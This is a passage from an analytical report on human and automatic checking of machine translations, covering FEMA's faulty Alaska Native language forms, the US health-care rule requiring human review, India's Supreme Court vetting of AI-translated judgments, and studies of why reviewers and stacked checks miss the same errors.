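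FEMA ended the contract in January 2023. Early reports conflicted on its cost, which High Country News later clarified. FEMA had agreed to pay $27,800 but, according to the company's chief executive, Caroline Lee, paid only $5,116.41 before the contract expired. The company refunded $3,385.13, the amount it had billed for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq.

FEMA told KYUK in January 2023 that it was "no longer working" with Accent on Languages, but a federal database showed nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the company since September 2022. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) also reports that the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, opened an investigation because of the station's reporting. The office wanted to know whether FEMA had "systemic problems" in its work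 with Indigenous communities in Alaska. It does not appear to have published a result.

FEMA said that nobody was refused aid because of the errors. That may be true, since people could also register in person or by phone, and many residents can fill out a form in English. But FEMA would have no record of people who gave up before applying.

There is no evidence that an AI system produced these texts. Lee did not explain how the errors happened, and copying phrases from an online collection does not require AI. The case is still relevant because FEMA had no working check, so it would have been just as unprepared for bad output from a language model. Holton and Kristi Cruz, an attorney who spoke to High Country News, could not identify any quality control system for such contracts.

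Unlike some of the other languages discussed here, Central Yup'ik has plenty of readers, and almost any of them could have rejected these documents without seeing the English. But FEMA would have needed someone to compare a form with the original to catch a missing "not" in otherwise fluent text.

### A second review, and new questions in 2025

In 2025, a FEMA spokesperson told High Country News that the agency now uses only "Alaska-based vendors" for Alaska Native language translations and gives priority to vendors in the areas a disaster has hit. It also requires a second quality-control review of every translation.

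A vendor in Alaska is more likely to know Yup'ik speakers, but there may still be no one at the company who reads Yup'ik. The second review could be a much stronger safeguard if the reviewer knows the language, works independently of the translator and compares the text with the English. FEMA did not say whether its reviewers meet these conditions. Accent on Languages also promised a new review team and said its translators must now sign affidavits, which make it easier to hold a translator responsible but do not help a buyer find errors.

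In October 2025, the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region. Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages. According to its website, its tools "combine AI and human expertise", though clients can choose only human translators. The advertisement asked for written translations made with a computer-assisted translation tool. Such tools may supply machine drafts or just store earlier translations, so this does not show that Prisma planned to use AI for Yup'ik.

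FEMA declined to say whether it would use Prisma in Alaska. Hiring Prisma, a Minneapolis company, would seem to break FEMA's policy on Alaska-based vendors, unless FEMA counted the individual translators as the vendors. KYUK's December 2025 interview, *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*, left the matter unresolved, and no later report appears to have settled it.

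Jimmie, one of the translators Prisma contacted, would have been happy to translate for FEMA but had questions about working with the company. She also doubted that AI could handle Yup'ik's complex words. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, worried that companies could train AI on Indigenous translators' work and then profit from it without involving their communities. Speakers who distrust a company may also refuse to review its translations, which would make checking harder.

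### When US health care needs a human reviewer

Health care has a legal rule on checking machine translation. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes. Its regulations apply to organisations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to HHS itself and to the law's insurance marketplaces. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, says this covers virtually every organisation in the health care system. The regulations do not cover FEMA's disaster-aid forms.

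Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language

Instructions for taking a blood thinner would meet all three conditions. A notice about where to park might meet none.

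Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a qualified translator must have shown that they can write and understand both English and the other language. They must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. This is close to this report's definition of a qualified checker. The regulation names no exam or certificate, so a hospital has to decide what counts as proof. Hospitals can do that fairly easily for Spanish, but for a language that nobody on the staff reads, they may have to trust a contractor's word, as FEMA did.

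The regulation does not define "review" either. A translator who compares every sentence with the English has clearly reviewed the text, but skimming the translation for odd wording may not be enough.

HHS explained its choices in the Federal Register (2024). Some commenters wanted a human to check every machine translation. One pointed to a state health department's website where the statement that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required" had become "is not necessary" in Spanish. Insurers and other providers replied that machine translation can reduce costs, and others wanted an exception for emergencies. HHS required review only under the conditions above and recommended that organisations warn patients that any unreviewed translation may contain errors.

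It also made some allowance for emergencies. If a paramedic has no other way to communicate with a patient, machine translation may be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as is practical. Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation* describes an HHS position from before the 2024 rule that automated translation was acceptable only if a qualified translator reviewed and corrected it.

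The duty was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026, and it appears to remain in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down only the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026).

In late July, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so the review requirement in Section 1557 survives. But organisations rarely hand out bad translations in order to discriminate, so people harmed by one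 will find it harder to use Title VI. The National Health Law Program objected to a similar change by the Justice Department partly because of its effect on people with limited English.

### Federal guidance since 2025

Outside this regulation, federal policy has moved towards fewer translations and more use of AI. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a Clinton-era order requiring agencies to provide language services. Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo on the new policy on 14 July. According to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025), the memo encourages agencies to decide which services would work better in English only, and to use AI where they still need translations.

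The memo's reason for considering AI is that it could be one of several "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers", according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025). MultiLingual's *United States Justice Department Issues Guidance on English-Only Language Policy* reports that the memo also withdrew the Justice Department's earlier guidance on language access and suspended LEP.gov, a federal website with language-access resources.

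This is a marked change from the advice that agencies gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. A training programme described by FEMA listed practices that had worked for states, including limiting machine translation and having qualified people review it.

A memo cannot repeal a regulation, so a hospital that translates discharge instructions with AI still needs a reviewer, as does HHS when it runs its own health programmes. But FEMA's second review appears to be its own policy, so the agency could drop it more easily. The memo may also make reviewers harder to find, because an agency that cuts back its language services may lose the staff and contractors who could check an AI translation.

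### When there is nobody to review the translation

The health regulation does not exempt languages that have no available reviewer. One commenter asked HHS what to do when a patient speaks a rare dialect and nobody can find a qualified interpreter. HHS explained when a relative may interpret but did not resolve the problem. It said elsewhere that it can consider a provider's location and the time of day when deciding whether the provider took reasonable steps. A rural clinic might therefore have a defence, but no clear instructions to follow.

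The clinic may be able to wait for a reviewer when translating a leaflet about a vaccination programme planned months ahead, but a patient leaving hospital on a Friday needs to know that evening how many tablets to take. The regulation requires language services to be timely as well as accurate. For emergencies, HHS advises giving the patient the machine translation first and checking it later. This works only if the clinic can still reach the patient when the reviewer finds an error.

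A cautious hospital can also avoid the review requirement by handing over the English leaflet untranslated, because the requirement applies only when an organisation uses machine translation. It would still have a general duty to take reasonable steps to help the patient understand. The untranslated leaflet would be better than gibberish for a patient whose neighbour reads English, but much worse than a mostly accurate translation for a patient with no such help.

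An interpreter is often the best substitute. The patient can ask questions, and the interpreter can ask the patient to repeat the instructions, which may reveal a misunderstanding. Interpreters may also be easier to find than translators for languages that people rarely write, because the regulation requires qualified interpreters to show proficiency in speaking the language and qualified translators to be able to write it.

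If nobody speaks both English and the patient's language, the regulation allows relay interpreting, in which two interpreters work through a third language. For a K'iche' speaker, one would interpret between K'iche' and Spanish and the other between Spanish and English. The extra step adds a risk of error, and the patient goes home without written instructions, although a recording of the conversation could help.

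The worst outcome may be that someone signs off on a translation without reading it properly or without knowing the language well enough. Cruz says agencies often rely on a bilingual employee, who is not necessarily a qualified translator. Dynamic Language's *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557* claims that most organisations cannot tell from their records which translations a human reviewed. The company sells language services and has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the claim is plausible.

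Suppose a clinic has 100 machine-translated leaflets and 40 contain a harmful error. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors leaves eight faulty leaflets. A person who signs all 100 without reading them leaves 40, and doctors may trust those 40 more than they would if nobody had signed them. Withholding all the leaflets keeps the 40 faulty ones from patients, but also the 60 sound ones. Whether that is the right choice may depend on whether patients can reach an interpreter by phone or would have to guess.

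A signature is more useful if the record also shows who reviewed the text, which version they read and what they changed. The clinic could then ask a second speaker to recheck a few leaflets. It would also have to pay reviewers for enough time to read the leaflets, a problem Indian courts face when they pay people to vet translated judgments.

### The case for and against the duty

The main argument for mandatory review is that an organisation can save money on translation while other people suffer from the mistakes. If a mistranslated hospital leaflet leads a patient to take the wrong dose, neither the patient nor the doctor can easily detect the error. The Seattle results for Somali also support mandatory review. Without a legal requirement, a hospital under financial pressure could decide that fluent-looking text was good enough.

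One argument against the human-review rule is that it covers Spanish and Somali alike. In Seattle, machine and professional Spanish translations had harmful errors equally often, so reviewing Spanish machine translations may add cost and delay for little benefit. Somali translations need review much more, but fewer people can review them. HHS has said it will keep watching the technology and revisit the rule as needed. It could eventually relax the rule for particular languages and kinds of text, but it would first need bilingual people to grade the translations, since scores from automatic back-translation would not be enough.

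A second objection is that requiring human review can leave people with no translation at all. This is persuasive for languages with no available reviewer, but weak for a language like Yup'ik, where an agency can find readers by contacting the communities it is trying to serve. If lawmakers exempted every small language, agencies could use the exemption to avoid looking for reviewers.

The duty to review also covers machine translation but not human translation. Organisations must use a qualified translator for human translation, but the regulation does not require a second person to check the result, and professional translators make harmful errors too, as the Seattle study found. If a hospital had bought the FEMA texts as human translations, it would not have had to get them reviewed. Using them would have broken the rule that translators must be qualified, but a hospital with no reader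 of Yup'ik might not have noticed.

The duty of human review therefore seems worth keeping for high-stakes machine translation, with two changes. First, an organisation publishing in a language it cannot read should have an independent speaker look at the text beforehand, whether a person or a machine translated it. This might take minutes for a public notice, and it would catch a brochure in the wrong alphabet or a form full of folklore, though not every wrong dose. Second, if a real search finds no qualified reviewer, the organisation should be allowed to provide an unreviewed translation alongside the original, with a spoken or written warning that nobody has checked it and an interpreter whenever one is available. Some patients would still receive wrong instructions, but they and their doctors would know not to rely on the translation alone.

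## AI translation of Indian Supreme Court judgments

India's Supreme Court pays lawyers and retired judges to check AI translations of its judgments, much as the US health regulation requires for a hospital's critical documents. India's Constitution makes English the language of the Supreme Court and, with some exceptions, of the states' top courts, the High Courts. But only about 10% of Indians are comfortable reading English, according to *MILPaC*, a test of legal translation into Indian languages (Mahapatra, Datta and colleagues, 2023). Most people therefore cannot read a judgment in their own case.

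The Court launched its translation software, SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), in November 2019 for nine languages. Supreme Court Observer's *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023* (2023) reports only 2,283 translated judgments by January 2023, 2,106 of them in Hindi. The Court's registry now works with the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, to translate judgments into 18 languages, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025).

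### From the English text to the portal

In December 2006, two Supreme Court judges decided the civil appeal Avtar Singh v. Gurdial Singh. The Gujarat High Court's website now has a Gujarati translation of the judgment.

Under the current programme, a judgment starts as an English text on eSCR, the Supreme Court's free online law reports. An AI tool such as SUVAS drafts the translation, and a High Court that works in the target language finds someone to vet it. The courts then publish the translation online with a disclaimer. A committee of judges at each High Court monitors the work and meets regularly with a Supreme Court committee. It is unclear whether anyone rereads a translation after the vetter finishes.

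*Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and Advocates* (Dudeja, 2023), an email from the Delhi High Court, gave the city's district judges three days to send in the names of potential vetters. The Supreme Court wanted panels of retired judges, serving and trainee judicial officers, retired translators, and advocates from the district courts. Advocates would preferably have at least three years' experience and would earn 100 rupees a page, about $1.20 at the time.

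An advocate who reads English judgments and argues in Hindi has all three kinds of knowledge a qualified checker needs. But the email did not ask for proof of language skills, and a retired translator may know less law than an advocate.

### An hour for each judgment

The Supreme Court wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi before 26 November 2023, India's Constitution Day. That was 74 days after the email.

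Suppose a typical judgment has 15 pages of 400 words and the Hindi version is equally long. A vetter who reads both versions at 200 words a minute needs:

15 × 400 × 2 / 200 = 60 minutes

Reading 36,000 judgments at an hour each would take 36,000 hours, or about 486 hours a day until the deadline. The courts would need 81 vetters working six hours every day, including weekends, or 162 if correcting the Hindi took as long as reading it. The page count and reading speed are assumptions, and judgments twice as long would double these numbers. The courts of northern India have enough lawyers for this, but most of them already have full-time work.

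The Court missed the deadline. On Constitution Day, its portal had 21,388 of 36,068 judgments in Hindi, according to Times of Ahmedabad's *Supreme Court's portal containing judgments in Hindi launched* (2023). Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud said the rest would follow after vetting. This is mildly reassuring, because the Court could have met the deadline by publishing unvetted drafts.

Paying vetters by the page is a weaker point, because it rewards skimming. In December 2024, the Court was still paying 100 rupees for each page of the English original, with no separate budget for the translation project, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024). A vetter who spends two hours reading and correcting a 15-page judgment earns 750 rupees an hour, while one who skims the Hindi in 15 minutes earns 6,000. The Court could find out how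 often vetters skim by planting a few errors in the drafts and counting how many they correct.

### Where the translations are missing

By 6 December 2024, the portal had 36,324 judgments in Hindi and 42,765 translations in the other 17 languages combined. The most recent breakdown by language, in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of local language in courts* (2024), is for 27 September. The table shows ten of the 18 languages.

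| Language | Supreme Court judgments translated |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 36,302 |
| Punjabi | 21,183 |
| Malayalam | 2,575 |
| Tamil | 2,559 |
| Bengali | 989 |
| Santali | 31 |
| Konkani | 16 |
| Garo | 7 |
| Khasi | 3 |
| Kashmiri | 1 |

If a court publishes translations only after vetting them, a shortage of vetters should lead to missing translations rather than bad ones. Figures from the north-eastern state of Meghalaya fit this pattern. Its High Court had translated only six of its judgments into Garo and five into Khasi, two of the state's languages. A Garo speaker will therefore almost never find a translation, but is also unlikely to be misled by a bad one.

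A lack of qualified people cannot be the only reason for these gaps. Bengali has far more speakers than Punjabi, and plenty of lawyers, but less than a twentieth as many translated judgments. The Punjab and Haryana High Court had translated more of its own judgments than any other High Court, so much may depend on the effort each court puts into translation. For Garo, the software may also be too weak to produce a draft worth correcting. The counts don't measure the quality of the seven Garo translations.

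More recent totals are patchy. The New Indian Express' *‘For common cause’* (2026) puts the number of Hindi judgments at about 30,000, which is probably a loose estimate because it is below the ministry's figure from two years earlier. The High Court in Allahabad, in the Hindi-speaking state of Uttar Pradesh, has grown much faster. It had translated 8,338 of its judgments into Hindi by September 2024, and LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reports that it reached 100,000 in October 2026 with help from AI. (A lakh is 100,000.)

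If the two Allahabad figures count the same kind of judgment, the court added about 92,000 in two years. Reading them all at an hour each would take about 30 people working full time. A large court could manage that, but the figures don't show whether this one did.

### When "leave granted" means a holiday

In September 2026, Supreme Court judge K.V. Viswanathan told an audience of lawyers that he had been curious how his first judgment for the Court would read in Hindi. Like many judgments, it opened with "Leave granted". The AI translated this as "chutti swikriti", which a litigant would understand as approval of their holiday.

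In law, "leave" means permission. Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026) explains that the Court can dismiss a special leave petition, a request for permission to appeal, without giving reasons. "Leave granted" means that the Court has accepted the petition as a full appeal and must now give a reasoned judgment.

A system trained mostly on general text has probably had far more examples of "leave" meaning time off than permission to appeal. "Leave granted" is also a complete sentence at the start of the judgment, so a system that translates one sentence at a time has no context for choosing the right meaning. The Hindi translation, "chutti swikriti", reads naturally and would pass a fluency check. Back-translation could also miss the error, because the Hindi can go back into English as "leave granted", and a judge who read only the English would see the correct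 phrase.

A Hindi-speaking lawyer would notice this mistake at once, and the developers could prevent it by adding the phrase to a glossary. Mistranslations of other legal terms are more dangerous because they still sound like legal language. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, give the example of translating "accused" as "convict", which implies that a person on trial has already been found guilty.

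Viswanathan's anecdote is about one phrase, so it provides no error rate. The news report does not say whether the tool was SUVAS or whether a vetter had seen the text.

### Tests by outside researchers

Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for SUVAS, before or after vetting. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other systems.

Mahapatra and colleagues asked five law students to rate translations by Google, Microsoft and IndicTrans, an academic system for Indian languages. The students asked to rate suitability for legal use separately from meaning, because a synonym can preserve a sentence's meaning but legal drafting sometimes requires one exact word. The table gives their average ratings out of 5 for 50 passages from Indian statutes, with meaning first and suitability for legal use second.

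| Language | IndicTrans | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.65 / 4.07 | 4.32 / 3.80 | 3.13 / 2.52 |
| Marathi | 4.00 / 3.46 | 3.60 / 2.46 | 1.94 / 1.16 |
| Tamil | 4.00 / 3.76 | 3.84 / 3.72 | 3.02 / 2.78 |

Every system scored lower on legal use than on meaning. IndicTrans, the students' favourite for statutes, also mistranslated legal terms most often. Across the statutes and a set of official questions and answers, the students found such errors in 5.1% of its translations, compared with 1.1% for general terms. Google and Microsoft more often left part of the text in English, which is easier for a reader to notice than a mistranslated term.

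The test is small and dates from 2023. Hindi had two raters and the other languages had one each. The two Hindi raters' scores for the legal suitability of the translated statutes correlated at only 0.43. The passages came from statutes and official guidance, whereas judgments contain narrative and legal argument.

Later work on Hindi relies on automatic scores. *From Scratch to Fine-Tuned* (2025) describes an entry in an English-to-Hindi legal translation competition. After training on legal text, a translation model scored 46.03 out of 100 for word overlap, and the paper concludes that the model is effective in "real-world settings". The score doesn't support that conclusion, because one wrong word for "leave" would barely change it. Mahapatra and colleagues found that such scores often matched the law students' ratings poorly, except on Hindi statutes.

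Singh and colleagues tested translation of court judgments into Mizo, which has about 830,000 speakers in north-eastern India and is not one of the programme's 18 languages. Professional translators produced 13,168 sentence pairs, and the researchers used most of them to fine-tune a version of Meta's NLLB. After fine-tuning, the word-overlap score on the test sentences rose from 20.31 to 27.47.

The model did worst on sentences chosen for their legal terms. Mizo translators keep English words such as "court" and "affidavit" but nearly always translate "accused". In 50 of the 230 sentences, the model kept an English word where the translators had used a Mizo one. In five others, it chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as one meaning "troublemaker" for "accused". Those five are about 2% of the sentences, but a judgment can have hundreds of sentences.

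If the Supreme Court keeps the AI drafts, it could evaluate its system with little effort by comparing a sample of them with the vetted versions and counting the corrections that changed the meaning. This would miss any errors the vetters overlooked, but the court would learn how much they correct and which terms the software gets wrong.

The courts have published little of this kind. In ThePrint's early report *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, officials said they were testing the tools for at least 90% accuracy and would need people for the remaining 10%. They did not explain how they measured accuracy, and someone still has to read the whole judgment to find the faulty 10%. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government overview, says committees oversee quality but gives no results.

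### Which version counts

The same officials told ThePrint that they did not want to publish translations with a disclaimer, because a translation should be authentic before it became public. The courts later added disclaimers anyway. The one on the Gujarati judgment limits the translation to helping litigants understand the case. For all other purposes, including carrying out the court's orders, "the English version of the judgment shall be authentic". The Calcutta High Court uses almost the same words, and Bar and Bench found them on Hindi judgments that the Delhi High Court had translated with SUVAS.

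A mistranslation therefore cannot change anyone's legal rights, which makes it less serious than a wrong dose in a medical leaflet. It can still harm a litigant who misreads the outcome and misses the deadline for an appeal. The disclaimer gives little protection to someone who cannot read the English version, and it does not mention that software wrote the first draft. A better notice would say so and advise readers to ask a lawyer or legal aid office before acting on the text.

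Translation into English matters more directly because appeal judges may rely on it to decide a case. In October 2025, two Supreme Court judges complained about the English translation of a civil court's judgment in Zoharbee v. Imam Khan. "Each word, every comma has an impact", they wrote (quoted in Daksha Legal's *In matters of law, words are of indispensable importance*, 2025). *India’s Supreme Court Flags Faulty English Translation of Trial Court Verdict* (The Law Reporters, 2025) reports that another bench had raised similar concerns that March. Neither account attributes the problems to AI, and poor human translations of legal texts were a problem long before SUVAS.

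In a live case, the opposing party has a reason to look for mistakes in a translation, and the Court can punish the party that filed it. LiveLaw's *SC Slaps Costs On Litigant For Incorrect English Translation* (2019) describes a litigant who filed a faulty English translation of a High Court judgment. The Court ordered the litigant to pay 25,000 rupees and then allowed a fresh filing.

No such opponent checks a published Hindi or Gujarati translation for its readers, and there appears to be no public procedure for reporting an error or marking a corrected version. The Supreme Court has an opportunity to create one, because the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran (2026) reported in November that the Court had released its first draft rules on AI in the courts. If each translation had a link for reporting mistakes and a dated list of corrections, lawyers who read both languages could help the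 vetters.

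## How errors pass through several checks

Most of the translations in the previous sections went through at least one check, and some through several, but errors still reached readers. The errors got past the checks in six main ways.

A back-translator sometimes repairs the error, for example when they already know the Bible verse. Programs can do this too, as Somers showed with "tit for tat". An automatic score may also fail to reflect the error. For example, losing a "not" would barely change a medical leaflet's LaBSE score. Even when a score works well, the review cut-off leaves some errors unchecked, as it would many in the Pali translations.

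Other errors get past people who do read the text. A checker who knows the source can read the expected meaning into the translation, as Apal speakers did for twenty years with an ambiguous term for crucifixion. A reviewer who is in a hurry or finds the draft fluent may not compare it closely with the original. India's courts take this risk by paying vetters by the page, though nobody has shown that the vetters skim. Sometimes nobody checks the text at all. FEMA apparently published its Alaska Native translations before anyone who knew the languages had seen them.

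A check can also correctly flag a bad translation without stopping people from using it. Some doctors would have handed over the Chinese instructions about seizure drugs even though COMET-QE had given the translation its lowest label.

For most of these routes, there are examples but no data on how often they occur. The exception is a reviewer overlooking an error in a fluent draft, which researchers can measure by planting errors in a translation and counting how many of those errors people correct.

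### What people miss when they correct machine translation

The Indian vetters do this kind of correction, which translators call post-editing. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had added 13 critical errors by hand, such as a wrong number or a removed negation. Six translators worked without help. The other 18 saw highlights on suspected errors, based on a quality estimation model, the translation model's uncertainty, or earlier translators' edits.

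The translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights corrected 60–63%. The removed negation was harder to correct than most. Three of the six translators without highlights restored it, but only seven of the 18 with highlights did, even though the error was highlighted for 15 of them. Those who left it uncorrected may have taken the highlight for a false alarm, since several translators complained that the highlights "often weren't actual mistakes".

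van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, ran a similar test with eight professionals translating from English into Dutch. They fixed 62.5% of the planted critical errors unaided and about 91% with highlights. This improvement is too large to expect in practice, because the two highlighting programs had found only 11 and 10 of the 16 errors, and the researchers marked the rest by hand. If translators fix 91% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, the program that found 11 would raise the total to about 82%.

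In both studies, most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results showed that the highlights had helped, which suggests that reviewers are poor judges of how much they overlook.

These professionals could read both texts and worked in languages with plenty of translators. Planted errors may be harder or easier to notice than natural ones, and 13 or 16 errors is a small sample. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a qualified reviewer catches nearly everything. In the earlier example of a clinic with 40 faulty leaflets, a reviewer who caught only 44% would miss about 22 instead of eight.

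More fluent drafts can be harder to correct. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada asked 28 students to correct a Japanese translation of a passage about Steve Jobs. The translation, by Google's newer system, contained 10 major errors, and the students corrected 68% of them on average. In an earlier experiment with the same passage, an older and clumsier Google system made 31 major errors, and a different group of students corrected 77.7%. The newer system's errors looked more like a human translator's, which may explain why students missed a larger share. Even so, the better draft led to a more accurate finished text, with an average of 3.2 major errors left, down from 6.9.

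Readers who aren't responsible for correcting the text may also judge it by how fluent it is. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) reports a small pilot survey in which people reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning.

Reviewers can also add errors. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, had 20 students correct ChatGPT's Spanish translations of a short German news item about inflation. Eight students handed in work with no recorded problems. The other twelve had a total of 67 ChatGPT errors to correct. They corrected 37, left 23 and replaced seven with different errors, and they introduced 28 new errors where ChatGPT had been right. That left 58 errors, only nine fewer than before. Many concerned terminology, verb tense or punctuation and would not count as major, and the students' German was only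 intermediate. But the Apal typing error that turned "die" into "be" was also introduced during a correction, so corrections made late in the process need to be checked too.

A draft also influences the wording of the final text. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 segments that people had corrected after machine translation from English into Hindi. In 55% of them, the corrected version was closer to the draft the editor had worked from than to a newer model's translation, and in 24% it was closer to the newer translation. This is expected when people correct a text rather than retranslate it, and it does not show how many errors survived. But editors in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) often chose a candidate translation other than the one with the best automatic score, even though they could see the scores.

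There is less evidence that hurrying causes errors. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between a translator's speed and how much the text improved. But those translators set their own pace, and the fast ones may have been more skilled, so we can infer little from this result about a lawyer who can earn more by skimming.

### Why a second check helps less than expected

An obvious response to these miss rates is to add another check. If the checks fail independently, the share of errors that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates:

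share missed by all = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Here m₁ is the share of errors that the first check misses, m₂ the share that the second misses, and so on for k checks. If each check misses 40% of errors, two checks together miss 16% and three miss 6.4%. Independence means that when one check misses an error, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it too.

The Pali study makes it possible to test this. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* reports which of the 207 major errors in its sample each method placed among the riskiest 600 of 3,000 translations. Back-translation caught 139 and missed 68, or 32.9%. The combination of source novelty and disagreement among models caught 147 and missed 60, or 29.0%. If the two methods failed independently, the share they both missed would be:

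0.329 × 0.290 = 0.095

That is about 20 errors, so together they should have caught about 187, or 90%. But 128 of the errors they caught were the same:

139 + 147 − 128 = 158

Together, the novelty, disagreement and back-translation checks caught 76% of the major errors and missed 49, about two and a half times as many as predicted. Back-translation caught 67% of the major errors, but only 11 of the 60 (18%) that novelty and disagreement had missed.

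The likely reason is that errors which are hard for one check are often hard for another. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each check misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 70%. Each check then misses 40% overall. Even if the checks are independent within each half, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25% instead of the 16% that the simple formula predicts. The formula needs another term:

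share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + c

The covariance, c, measures how strongly the two checks tend to miss the same errors. It is 0.09 in this example and about 0.14 in the Pali data. If each check were best at finding what the other missed, c would be negative, and the pair would catch more errors than independent checks would.

One wrong word in an ordinary sentence might be hard for the Pali methods to catch. The passage would not look unusual, the models' translations would differ only slightly, and back-translation would reproduce most of the letters. The sample may exaggerate the overlap because it contains many obvious errors that almost any method would catch. Metzger also chose the sample partly by novelty and disagreement, so the overlap in the full collection could differ.

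Catching 158 errors also takes more reading. Each method produced a list of 600 translations, and the combined list would have between 619 and 1,072, depending on how many sound translations appear on both. An expert who had read the novelty-and-disagreement list would have to read up to 472 more translations to find 11 more errors. When Metzger merged the methods into a single ranking and kept the list at 600, the list caught 72.5% of the major errors, or about 150, only three more than novelty and disagreement caught without back-translation.

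People also tend to miss the same errors. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, none of the six translators who worked without highlights corrected any of three wrong acronyms, while all six removed an unwanted addition. On average, each missed 56% of the 13 errors. If their misses were independent, two translators would both miss 32% of the errors. Across all possible pairs of the six, the actual figure was 39%. This is only a rough guide to how a real team would do, because some pairs mix Italian and Dutch translators.

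The European Commission has a second person revise translations that a colleague has post-edited. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) examined 902 segments from its German department. They counted 630 mistranslations and terminology errors in the machine drafts based on the first editors' changes, and another 54 based on the revisers' changes.

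The second readers made slightly more of these corrections in sentences where the machine had made the same type of error, about 0.03 more for each original error. Vardaro and colleagues think the machine's draft had primed the first editors, making it harder for them to find the right solution, but difficult sentences would produce the same pattern. The effect is small, and the second readers were clearly useful. However, the study counted only changes that someone made, so its figures exclude errors that both readers missed.

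### Which checks to combine

Checking translations with two similar models catches few more errors than using the better one alone. In the Pali study, the stronger panel of LLM judges caught 169 of the 207 major errors among the translations it ranked in the riskiest tenth. The weaker panel, drawn from the translators' own class, caught 127, but only five of these were errors the stronger panel had missed. Together they caught 174, while independent panels would have caught about 192. A project that can already afford the stronger judges would gain little by adding the weaker ones. The true overlap could be even larger, because the stronger judges also helped to label the errors.

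Studies outside translation have found the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In its preliminary analysis, models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend. Two strong models might therefore share a misreading of an easy Pali passage as well as a hard one.

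Using a different kind of program may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialised decision models and found that the two tended to make errors in the same places. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and also tried to read each model's judgement from its internal activity with small programs called probes. With probes, the share of false claims that both models misjudged fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers.

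A model and a native speaker should miss fewer of the same errors, because they have different weaknesses. A Yup'ik speaker would immediately reject a form full of folklore, while a model that knows little Yup'ik might not. But a model can compare thousands of sentences with the English, a task that would tire a person. For example, AQuA found the incomplete Bible verse this way.

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that people and models detect different things. When models edited human translations, they mostly left overly literal passages alone and rewrote freer ones, while the human editor tended to do the opposite. But the models changed 87–99% of the segments, compared with 52% for the human editor, and edits to nearly every segment don't help in choosing which ones a person should read.

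The benefit of a second check also depends on the type of error. If a translation drops a "not" but still reads fluently, a native speaker who sees only the translation adds little to the model's check. The speaker adds a useful second check if they explain what the sentence means and someone compares that explanation with the source. Nobody appears to have measured how often a model and a native speaker miss the same errors in a low-resource language.

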